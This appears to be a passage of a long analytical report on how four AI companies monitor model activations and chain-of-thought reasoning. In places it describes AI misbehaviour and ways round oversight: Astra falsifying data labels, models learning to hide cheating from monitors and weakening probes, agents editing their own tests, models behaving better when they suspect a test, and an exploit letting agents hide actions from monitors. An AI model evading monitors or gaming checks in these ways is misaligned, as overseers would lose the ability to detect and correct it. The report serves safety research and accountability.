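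Gao argues mathematically that activations can't contain information about a model's behaviour that is missing from the complete text, because the model computes them from that text. But a person or a smaller model may be unable to extract the information from the text without doing the same computation. Activations can therefore be a practical source of evidence about things the model never says, as they were in Anthropic's audits.

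Oldfield and colleagues studied questions with only two possible answers, so the original activations might matter either more or less when an agent works for many hours.

### Outside tests

Outside testers can check for failures the monitor's builders did not expect. METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and OpenAI says it has mostly fixed them.

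A monitor can be harder to test on a better-behaved model because there are fewer real failures to test it on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation by Apollo Research in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Even if a monitor caught all 17, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 84%. Apollo also found that Astra said it suspected a test in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at another. Because of this and the three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

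Companies can get more examples of misbehaviour by instructing a model to misbehave, but instructed misbehaviour may look different inside the model from misbehaviour that arises by itself. For example, the Apollo deception probe did well on instructed lies, but those results did not carry over to lies that models had been trained to tell.

### Training against the monitor

When a monitor finds misbehaviour during training, an obvious response is to penalise the model. The danger is that the penalty depends on the alarm, not on the misbehaviour:

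reward = task score − λ × alarm score

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for passing its tests and loses 1 for setting off the monitor, so λ is 1. Honest work passes 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.4. Cheating always passes, so its reward is 0 if the monitor catches it, which is worse than honest work, and 1 if the monitor misses it, which is better. If the agent ever cheats without being caught, training will make undetected cheating more common, even if nobody wanted the agent to hide anything.

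Training can remove signs of risky behaviour from a model's written reasoning or its activations. Experiments have shown that models can sometimes weaken activation monitors. If a company has used a monitor as a training target, the monitor may therefore flag less because the model has improved or because the monitor no longer works, and its score can't distinguish the two.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to read the written reasoning, or chain of thought, of a stronger model, o3-mini. GPT-4o was an effective monitor, but penalising the thoughts it flagged led to the hidden cheating described earlier.

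OpenAI says it tries not to train its models' reasoning directly. Pachocki writes that the company has followed this rule since its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and that it hid that model's chain of thought from users partly to avoid pressure to supervise it. If users could read the reasoning, OpenAI would have more reason to train it to look acceptable. The company's practice of leaving the reward unchanged after an alarm serves the same purpose.

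The rule is becoming harder to follow. Pachocki notes that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, but this does not rule out indirect pressure.

Anthropic's public commitment is narrower and covers the monitor that checks its training data for reward hacking. Several of its researchers also joined Korbak and colleagues in recommending that developers consider how their decisions affect how easily a model's written reasoning can be monitored.

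Neither company's policy removes a weaker form of the same pressure, which arises when a company trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that sets off the fewest alarms. That version may be the one whose risky behaviour the monitor is worst at detecting. The company could check for this with a second monitor that it doesn't use in training or in choosing between versions.

The main studies of deployed probes, by Anthropic and Google, focus on misuse and do not examine whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade its probes, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research.

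### GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative, which increases the need for activation monitors that work. OpenAI measures this through monitorability, which it defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

In the standard tests, Astra performs a task and another model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The researchers know the correct answer. The monitor generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol when it could read only the chain of thought, although the gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer. It also did worse on Astra when it could read everything, but it did better on Astra when it could see only the actions and final answers.

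Much of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, or sometimes none. In one health test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave a seemingly independent reason. Oldfield and colleagues' monitors detected a similar influence in models that had written no reasoning, so monitoring activations could plausibly help here.

Astra can also control how it writes its reasoning much better than earlier models. Researchers gave it instructions such as using only lowercase letters while thinking. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Following such an instruction is harmless, but the ability to do so makes the written reasoning less trustworthy. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without written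 reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI released Astra because its other tests indicated that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI warns that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident in its current monitoring. It is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative.

Critics have focused on a feature of Astra's design called recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) explains in Fortune that such a model passes tokens through the same block of layers several times before producing text. For example, a 60-layer model that runs a block of 20 layers four times performs 120 layers of computation for each token it writes, so it can do more steps of reasoning without writing them down.

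Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring how many hidden steps a model's design allows. Researchers can calculate this number before training, but it doesn't replace tests of monitorability, because a model may not use all the steps available to it.

Each pass through the block still produces activations, which a probe could read even if they never recognisably influence a written thought. However, the probe's builders would have to decide which passes to read, and a probe trained on the last pass might work poorly on earlier ones.

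Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the development "may be the single worst" for AI safety to date, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Other critics told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because models might eventually do nearly all their reasoning out of sight if other companies adopted the method and took it further.

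OpenAI replies that Astra's decline in monitorability is largely unrelated to its use of recurrent depth. Pachocki told critics that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The reasons he gives include models' greater ability to work without written reasoning and to manipulate the reasoning they do write. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that design changes do not explain the increase in Astra's control over its chain of thought.

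Outsiders can't easily check this without a comparable model trained without recurrent depth. Pachocki's explanation is also compatible with some connection, since more hidden computation could help a model do more without written reasoning. But if Astra writes down less of its reasoning, a text monitor has less to read whatever the cause, so the case for monitoring activations doesn't depend on settling the dispute.

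## What the four companies have said and disclosed

When a company writes that it looks inside its models, it may be describing an experiment, a monitor that runs on every conversation, or something it hopes to build. Its statements are easier to judge after sorting them into four kinds:

- A research result comes from an experiment. OpenAI's persona features are an example, since Wang and colleagues found them in models they had trained on bad advice.
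- A tool in use runs on real work, as Google's probes for cyberattack requests do in Gemini.
- A measured result in use counts what such a tool did, for instance how many of last month's alarms were correct.
- An aim concerns the future, such as Pachocki's wish to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitoring of activations.

OpenAI's two-stage misuse system is live, but the recall figures for it come from a test set and don't measure its performance in use. Anthropic's refusal rate comes from real traffic, but it counts all refusals, whether or not they were mistakes.

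An Anthropic fellowship supported three of the researchers behind *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), but their probe is a research result, and the fellowship is not evidence that Anthropic runs it.

The table covers only statements about activations and leaves out monitors that read text.

| Company | Research result | Tool in use | Measured result in use | Aim |
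|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A persona feature separated misaligned models from aligned ones | Activation classifiers for misuse and for some agents' work | None published for the classifiers alone | Combine monitoring of activations and of written reasoning |
| Anthropic | Descriptions of activations helped an auditing agent find a hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts | A probe cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and analysis of activations before release | A 0.05% refusal rate for the whole cascade in a shadow deployment | Detect most model problems reliably by 2027 |
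| Google | New probe designs worked on prompts far longer than those in their training data | Probes for cyberattack requests in Gemini | None published | Help researchers compare a model's stated reasoning with its internal state |
| Meta | Errors in reasoning left detectable patterns in a model's computations | None named in the summaries of its 2026 safety reports | None found | None found |

The only number in the "measured result" column is for Anthropic's whole cascade, including the language model in its second stage. Outsiders therefore know how these tools perform mainly from the companies' own tests.

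### The July 2025 paper

The closest thing to a joint statement from the four companies is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Korbak and colleagues published in July 2025. It has 41 authors: 11 from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one, Joshua Saxe, from Meta. The other 18 worked elsewhere, including at the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research.

According to a note on its first page, the paper gives the views of its individual authors and not necessarily those of their institutions. Some authors were senior enough to influence company policy, including Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, but the paper does not commit any company to anything.

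Korbak and colleagues argued that models reveal their plans in text because they have to write out intermediate steps on hard tasks and often do so on easier tasks without needing to. Training could remove this tendency on easier tasks.

They asked developers to build tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's written reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If the reasoning became harder to monitor during training, for example, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model, or accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large improvement in alignment. They made no recommendation about whether to show the reasoning to users.

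The paper discusses activations mostly as a comparison for the chain of thought or as a danger, because harmful reasoning could take place in them while the text looks innocent. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer shapes the chain of thought much as it shapes activations, without grading either directly. Both may therefore contain things that training discourages a model from putting in its answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues expected fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models became able to do more of it internally.

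The paper suggests examining a model's internals to check whether the words that a text monitor relies on also matter there, but it does not propose an activation monitor. According to the paper, interpretability needs further breakthroughs before it can reliably oversee agents. The paper is not evidence that the four companies monitor activations, because it is about monitoring text and no company issued it.

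#### How the press reported it

Tech.co's *Big Tech Researchers Issue Strict Warning About How AI Thinks* first described the paper accurately, as a report from researchers at the four companies. A few lines later, the article described it as a "report from companies like Meta, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic" that offered new evidence of risk.

But the paper reports no new experiments. It reviews earlier findings and recommends more research into a method its title calls a fragile "opportunity". One Meta employee co-wrote the paper, but someone who read only the article could easily conclude that Meta had taken a position on monitoring.

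#### What the companies did afterwards

Companies have since done some of what Korbak and colleagues recommended, though not necessarily because of the paper. In October 2025, Google DeepMind researchers proposed two inexpensive measures in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Any capable language model can score both using the researchers' published prompt.

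OpenAI said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it now includes tests of monitorability in its system cards. The index is a set of grades from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. OpenAI also disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought, to a limited extent, while training some released models. It fixed the rewards and found no clear evidence that monitorability had suffered. This disclosure is more useful than a general promise not to train on the reasoning, because it shows that a company can break such a promise by accident.

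Korbak and colleagues warned about designs that let a model reason further without writing anything, and one of the studies they cited was about recurrent depth. In the paper, they asked developers only to weigh such designs and document their decisions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which uses recurrent depth, 14 months later. Pachocki, one of the paper's authors, defended it, which didn't necessarily contradict the paper. OpenAI did publish Astra's weaker monitorability results.

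### What executives and researchers have said

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's goal was to reach a point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also made a personal forecast, betting strongly that within 5–10 years (2030–2035) interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He compared this use of interpretability to an MRI scan.

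The deadline is either weeks or about a year away, depending on how one reads "by 2027". Even with natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's auditing agent missed the hidden objective in most attempts. That was one difficult problem, so the result doesn't show what share of all problems Anthropic can detect. Nobody has a list of all the problems a model might have, so it is hard to check whether Anthropic can detect "most" of them. Still, based on the published evidence, I would not say Anthropic is close to the goal.

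Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard", according to Axios. He thought auditors would need new techniques to keep up, and gave interpretability as one possible source.

Amodei also hoped that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically. Anthropic's probe cascade learns from labelled examples, which is a more modest method than the full understanding of a model that he had in mind, and testers still got past it.

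Writing in a personal capacity, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the essay's optimism in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He doubted that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, though he had once believed it was. His first version argued against the claim that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception. He later acknowledged that Amodei had not explicitly made such a strong claim, and apologised.

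#### Google DeepMind's "microscope"

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described Gemma Scope 2 as a microscope that lets researchers look inside models and "see what they're thinking about". Researchers can apply it to the Gemma models, but it doesn't monitor Gemini's users or Google's own agents.

Google DeepMind had mentioned differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state as one example of what the tools could help people study. When Axios repeated the description nine months later, it presented these differences as what researchers were "hunting for". Neither version includes results, such as how often the tools find a difference or how often the difference turns out to be real.

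The metaphor also sounds more ambitious than the research programme behind it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company's interpretability team announced in the same month that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead work on more practical problems and measure progress with test tasks. The team considered its understanding of models highly incomplete but useful, for example for drawing out secret knowledge.

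#### OpenAI's staff on persona features

TechCrunch's *OpenAI found features in AI models that correspond to different 'personas'* quotes Tejal Patwardhan, who works on evaluations at OpenAI, on her first reaction to the persona feature results: "Wow, you guys found it." Mossing, whose study of prompted probes is described above, compared the features to neurons whose activity goes along with a person's moods or behaviour.

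According to the subtitle of OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a persona feature "controls" emergent misalignment. The steering experiments support this claim for the models studied, but they don't show that one feature controls misalignment in general. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, adds a second group of features to the explanation, which suggests that the first account was incomplete.

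Patwardhan and Mossing were talking about a research result, so the activation classifiers in OpenAI's products may not track the persona features.

### Meta's method for checking reasoning

Meta's most relevant published research is about detecting mistakes in a model's reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), from two of Meta's AI laboratories and the University of Edinburgh, asked whether a wrong reasoning step leaves a recognisable pattern in the computation that produced it. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model.

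Each layer of such a model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token's list of numbers separately. The method has four steps:

1. Train a transcoder to imitate the MLP in each layer, and put the transcoders in the MLPs' place. A transcoder produces nearly the same output as the MLP but uses only a few features at a time, and a person can often interpret them.
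2. For each step of written reasoning, work backwards from the output to find the features and input tokens that influenced it most. The result is an attribution graph, a map of what influenced what.
3. Keep the most influential parts of the graph and summarise them in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected.
4. Train a classifier on those numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

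The artificial problems were easy to label because a program can check a step like 15 + 7 = 22. For school-level word problems, a larger Llama model labelled each step, and the researchers reviewed many of its labels by hand.

| Problems | AUROC of the graph method | AUROC of the best rival | AUROC of a linear probe | Correct steps flagged when the graph method catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
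| True-or-false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 37% |
| Word problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 80% |

The graph method ranked errors better than every alternative tested. The next-best methods used only the model's scores for candidate tokens, and the linear probe did little better than guessing. But that probe read the average activation over a step, and the Gemini results showed that averaging can perform badly. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their method with an attention probe or a rolling-mean probe, so we don't know whether it outperforms the best current probes.

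The false alarm rates are far too high for a monitor. Only 0.2% of the steps in the logic problems were wrong, or 20 in every 10,000. Catching 19 of those 20 would mean also flagging about 7,900 correct steps.

The classifier also did poorly on kinds of problem it hadn't trained on. After training on arithmetic, it scored 0.57 on word problems, and after training on word problems, it scored 0.46 on logic, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three kinds together restored most of its performance on arithmetic and word problems, but it scored only 0.65 on logic.

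There is weaker evidence that the shape of the graph matters much. Removing the measurements of how the graph was connected lowered the arithmetic score only from 0.92 to 0.91. Removing the measurements of how active and influential the features were lowered it to 0.88. Much of the useful information therefore seems to be in the features themselves.

The researchers corrected two errors by changing the strength of individual features. In one case, Llama had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the remaining 7 first. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the mistake to an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. In the other case, they strengthened a feature that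 was too weak. These two examples are good evidence that such features can cause errors, but not that the method can repair errors in general.

#### Errors are different from intentions

None of this detects risky intent, because the classifier was trained on labels that marked steps as correct or incorrect. Even a perfect error detector would miss an agent that correctly reasons that a stolen password will open a database and that nobody will notice because the logs are off. It would also flag a harmless maths tutor that writes 7 × 14 = 96.

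Researchers could try the same method with labels for deception or unauthorised actions, but intentions are difficult to label. The method also transferred poorly between two kinds of elementary mathematics, which is discouraging. Zhao and colleagues think it needs too much computing power to be a practical checker, and present it as a way to study why reasoning fails.

### Meta's 2026 safety reports

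Meta began publishing much more about safety in April 2026. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced an updated safety framework and a report on Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant.

According to the summary of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the system refuses dangerous requests, detects people who persistently try to misuse it, and tracks the long-term behaviour of potential attackers. Meta also runs monitors for misuse in cybersecurity. The summary doesn't specify whether any of these monitors read activations, text or account records.

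In July, Meta extended similar safeguards to outside developers who build products on the model, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the same risk ratings to a version that coordinates several agents.

The summaries of Meta's two main reports don't mention any activation monitor in use. Meta may still have one, but it hasn't given outsiders one to assess. Meta says in the July report that it withholds some details of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because publishing them could weaken the protection. But Anthropic and Google have published detailed studies of their probes, so a company can disclose that it reads activations without giving up the method.

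Meta's tests of what it calls "reliable monitorability" measure whether a model has the abilities it would need to undermine an automated monitor, not how well Meta's own monitors perform. One such ability is pursuing a hidden objective while doing assigned work, which Meta found Muse Spark struggled to do.

The results for version 1.1 were mixed. It scored 6.8 on SHADE-Arena, the tests in which an agent has a secret task, compared with 8.8 in the April report. But its score on a Google DeepMind test of situational awareness, or how well a model understands its own circumstances, rose from 29.3 to 55.1, and it passed two of Google DeepMind's four stealth tests, up from one. Meta still rated the risk of losing control of the model as moderate or lower.

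Activations might help Meta detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, as Anthropic found Claude can do. Apollo Research found that the original Muse Spark showed more evaluation awareness than any model it had tested before. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to release the model. On Meta's tests of dangerous capabilities, Muse Spark almost never mentioned being tested, but it could still have recognised the tests.

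Meta acknowledges in a footnote that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make a whole set of tests look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out. Reading the model's activations wouldn't settle the question, but it would give Meta a second source of evidence.

LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail for agents that Saxe co-wrote at Meta, is more relevant to live monitoring than the work on reasoning errors is. Korbak and colleagues cite it among the evidence that monitoring written reasoning can catch more misbehaviour than monitoring actions alone, but that evidence concerns text rather than internal activity.

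### The Future of Life Institute's assessments

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for plans to control misaligned models and for safeguards already in place. It found no such safeguards at any of the four companies. Google DeepMind had an early sketch of a plan, without technical details. The institute found no plan at Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta, although OpenAI had suggested some possible measures.

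That is now history. The summer 2026 edition, published in July, has an indicator for monitoring and control when a company uses its own models internally:

| Company | What the institute found on internal monitoring | Grade for existential safety | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A language model reviews coding agents' full conversations and written reasoning | D+ | C |
| Anthropic | A promise to centralise the logs of critical AI development and have AI analyse them | D+ | C+ |
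| Google DeepMind | A commitment to add safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable | D | C |
| Meta | A commitment to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and report to authorities where appropriate | F | D+ |

Of the four kinds of statement, OpenAI's entry is a tool in use, and the other three companies' entries are aims. All the monitoring described in detail is of text or logs.

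The index contains little about activation monitoring, partly because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI introduced its activation classifiers. The indicator also covers only misalignment during internal use, which excludes Google's and Anthropic's probes for misuse by users. The seven reviewers graded whole areas, so monitoring has no separate grade. It falls under the existential safety grade, along with each company's strategy, technical research and support for outside researchers.

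Some reviewers questioned the companies' reliance on interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring because "detection is not prevention". This criticism is fair when a company reviews an agent's actions days later. It is less convincing for Anthropic's misuse cascade, which can stop an answer partway through.

The institute also counted each company's publications on technical safety relevant to extreme risks. By the end of May 2026 it had found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and nine from Meta. These counts don't measure how much each company monitors its models.

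### What none of the four publishes

Someone trying to judge a deployed activation monitor would want several figures that none of the companies has made public:

- its recall and false positive rate on live traffic
- the share of its alarms that reviewers confirmed
- the number of real cases it caught that a text monitor missed
- its accuracy before and after the company updated the model

Recall on live traffic, meaning the share of risky behaviour that monitoring catches, is the hardest figure to obtain. OpenAI should still be able to publish an estimate for its agents, because it already reviews a random sample of their unflagged activity. The share of alarms that reviewers confirmed is easier to obtain, because they have already examined the alarms.

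Companies have good reason to withhold details that an attacker could use, such as the exact threshold or a list of phrases that a probe misses. Meta's concern about weakening its safeguards is harder to apply to an overall rate. An attacker who learned that reviewers had confirmed, say, 30% of last month's alarms would still not know how to word a request to avoid detection. A very low recall might encourage attackers, but customers and regulators would also have good reason to know about it.

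Outside reviews supply only some of the missing information. Diario TI reports that METR has reviewed the monitoring of agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies could remove confidential material before publication. Diario TI found no published review of Google DeepMind's system and did not cover Meta. In October 2026, METR concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards. Readers could use this review to check the risk report that Anthropic had published two months earlier.

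Amodei proposed that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed requiring the tests themselves because he thought the methods were too new for a law to specify. A disclosure rule limited to testing before release would produce more reports like Anthropic's system cards, but lawmakers would have to ask separately for the error rates of live monitors.

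## How internal monitoring fits into wider safety practice

A probe's score has an effect only when a company acts on it. The company may investigate the case, block a reply, pause a training run, change the training, or cite the result when deciding whether to release the model. How much evidence each step needs depends on the consequences of a mistake. The standards in this table are based on those consequences and are not any company's official rules.

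| Use of the signal | Evidence that should be enough | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Start an investigation | One score above the threshold | A reviewer's time or some computing |
| Block a reply | A high score, usually with a second check | A user loses a legitimate answer |
| Pause a training run | One serious alert that nobody can quickly explain | Hours or days of delay |
| Change the training | Confirmed cases with a known cause | A model that learns to hide the behaviour |
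| Support a release | Known recall for the misbehaviour in question, plus other kinds of evidence | Harm to the public |

OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* says that a flag calls for review and "does not establish" that the agent disobeyed its instructions. The monitor can also stop a conversation, but it works asynchronously, so an agent may already have deleted a file before the conversation stops. OpenAI advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

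Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, teams that want to continue must "conclusively determine" that the alert is false. This makes sense when a pause only delays work by hours and an escaped agent could do far more harm.

Such a rule works only if everyone knows who has to act. The September training run continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Control Room can now carry out a stop order within 35 seconds. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has stopped jobs this way, or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

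Changing the training requires stronger evidence because penalising a model for setting off the alarm can teach it to avoid the alarm. Suppose flags rise from 10 to 60 per 10,000 tasks, and investigators trace 45 of the 60 to coding problems where the agent can edit its own tests. The company can fix those problems without penalising the model for setting off the alarm. OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning make a similar distinction, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under these guidelines, graders should penalise attempts to exploit a training environment, but automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning.

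A release decision is harder because the evidence is often that nothing happened. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its work during a test. A monitor with 60% recall raises no alarm. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that the model did sabotage its work falls to

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 4.3%

With 95% recall, it would fall to about 0.6%. A company can't calculate this without knowing the monitor's recall. Even a good monitor reveals little about later behaviour if the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

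At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders helps weigh this evidence and recommends safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

### OpenAI's four layers of protection

In its November account of managing risk, OpenAI describes four layers of protection. Alignment makes a model less likely to attempt something harmful. Sandboxing limits what it can reach, blocking safeguards stop particular actions or replies, and monitoring detects problems so that someone can intervene. How much OpenAI relies on each layer changes as a model moves from research to public release, and the model must pass a safety review before each move.

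| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Restricted environments with no live internet access during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal use | More of the internet, Slack, company code and infrastructure | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| Public release | Tools and data that customers connect to it | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring as an additional layer |

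During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's alignment enough to depend on it, so it runs the model's code in sandboxes. It separates those sandboxes from the underlying computers with virtual machines and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out of this containment so that staff can find weaknesses before a model in training does.

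Sandboxing is less useful when models are used internally, because employees need them to have more access. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI's main concerns during internal use include agents bypassing security limits and sending sensitive data to unauthorised destinations.

According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring during research but does not use activation probes in frontier training runs.

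### Why layers can fail together

Defence in depth means using several layers of safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) borrowed the principle from nuclear safety and computer security. Its benefit depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons.

Suppose four safety layers each fail to stop 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, all four fail together in 0.01% of cases. If a shared weakness defeats every layer in 2% of cases, and each layer's overall failure rate is still 10%, all four fail together in about 2% of cases, or 200 times as often. Adding a fifth layer with the same weakness would hardly change the result.

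If all the reviewers in a monitoring system depend on the same records, none of them can catch an action missing from those records, and adding more reviewers who use them would not help. METR and Redwood Research discovered an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

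Evaluation awareness can also weaken the evidence from several safety layers at once. A model that recognises a test may behave well, which makes its alignment look better and gives the monitors less misbehaviour to detect. The company might then treat the good test results and the lack of alerts as independent evidence of safety, even though both have the same cause.

In a cascade, each later stage receives only the cases that earlier stages flag, so it cannot catch what they miss. Suppose three monitors each have 90% recall and make independent errors. Together they catch 99.9% of cases if any one of them can raise the alarm, but only 73% if all three must flag a case before anyone responds.

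Probes help most when their errors differ from those of text reviewers and their scores can affect the outcome. Anthropic's misuse cascade meets both conditions because the probe's score still counts towards the decision after the language model has reviewed the exchange. In OpenAI's system for monitoring agents, a text reviewer can dismiss the probe's alarm, and it reviews only the activity that the probe flags and the random 5% sample.

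### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It requires a company to explain how its layers of safeguards support that conclusion. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

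OpenAI's guidelines include live monitoring with high recall, alerts to a person on call and automatic pauses. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines also say developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them and set limits on evaluation awareness that can block further progress. The newspaper's summary doesn't specify whether the monitoring must read activations.

By November, according to Raj, OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. An approved case would not necessarily satisfy an aviation regulator, and OpenAI itself treats that standard as a distant goal.

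Apollo Research's new assessment shows where a probe might fit. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert oversight.
- Strong tests do not bring out attempts at subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

A probe could provide evidence for the third claim if its recall during internal use were known. It might help with the fourth if it detected subversion that left no sign in the text. It would do little for the first claim, which requires examining what the training rewarded.

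### The frameworks of Anthropic, Google and Meta

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares companies' frameworks for managing severe risks, as they stood in December 2025. Meta has since updated its framework, and Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, so the wording below is a baseline.

| Company | Operative words | Risks covered |
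|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safeguards are "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels" | Weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Capabilities that may pose "heightened risk of severe harm" without mitigation | These three, plus harmful manipulation and misalignment |
| Meta | If a critical risk "cannot be mitigated, we will stop development" | Cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons |

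None of these provisions requires activation monitoring. They specify a result and let the company choose the method, so a company could use either a probe or a text classifier to help bring risk to an acceptable level. METR's nine common elements include thresholds, safeguards at release and outside accountability, but no particular method of monitoring.

A company has more reason to monitor for the risks its safety framework covers. Google DeepMind's framework had a separate category for misalignment, whereas Meta's dealt with misuse in two areas. A company could follow Meta's framework without building a detector for deception. Meta's 2026 safety reports also assess loss of control.

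Anthropic's August risk report and Google's plans for internal use still rely mainly on monitoring text when they discuss agents. Anthropic comes closest to using activations in a safety argument, because its system cards include them as part of the evidence about a model before release. Arguing that a live probe keeps a working agent safe would be different, and would require error rates from live use, which the companies don't publish.

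### What outsiders can check

Customers of a closed model can read its answers and, if they run agents, record the agents' actions. They can't see the activations, so they have to trust the company's claim that a probe exists and works. Anyone with enough computing power can download a model such as Google's Gemma and record its activations, train probes on them or repeat a published experiment.

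Repeating an experiment on Gemma is a good way to test a method, but auditing the probes in Gemini would require Gemini's activations, the probes themselves and the thresholds Google uses. Open access also has a safety drawback, because someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out any monitor that came with it.

Outside assessors can fill part of this gap if companies give them access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies provided their most capable internal models, including the full chains of thought, and information about how they monitored AI use. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

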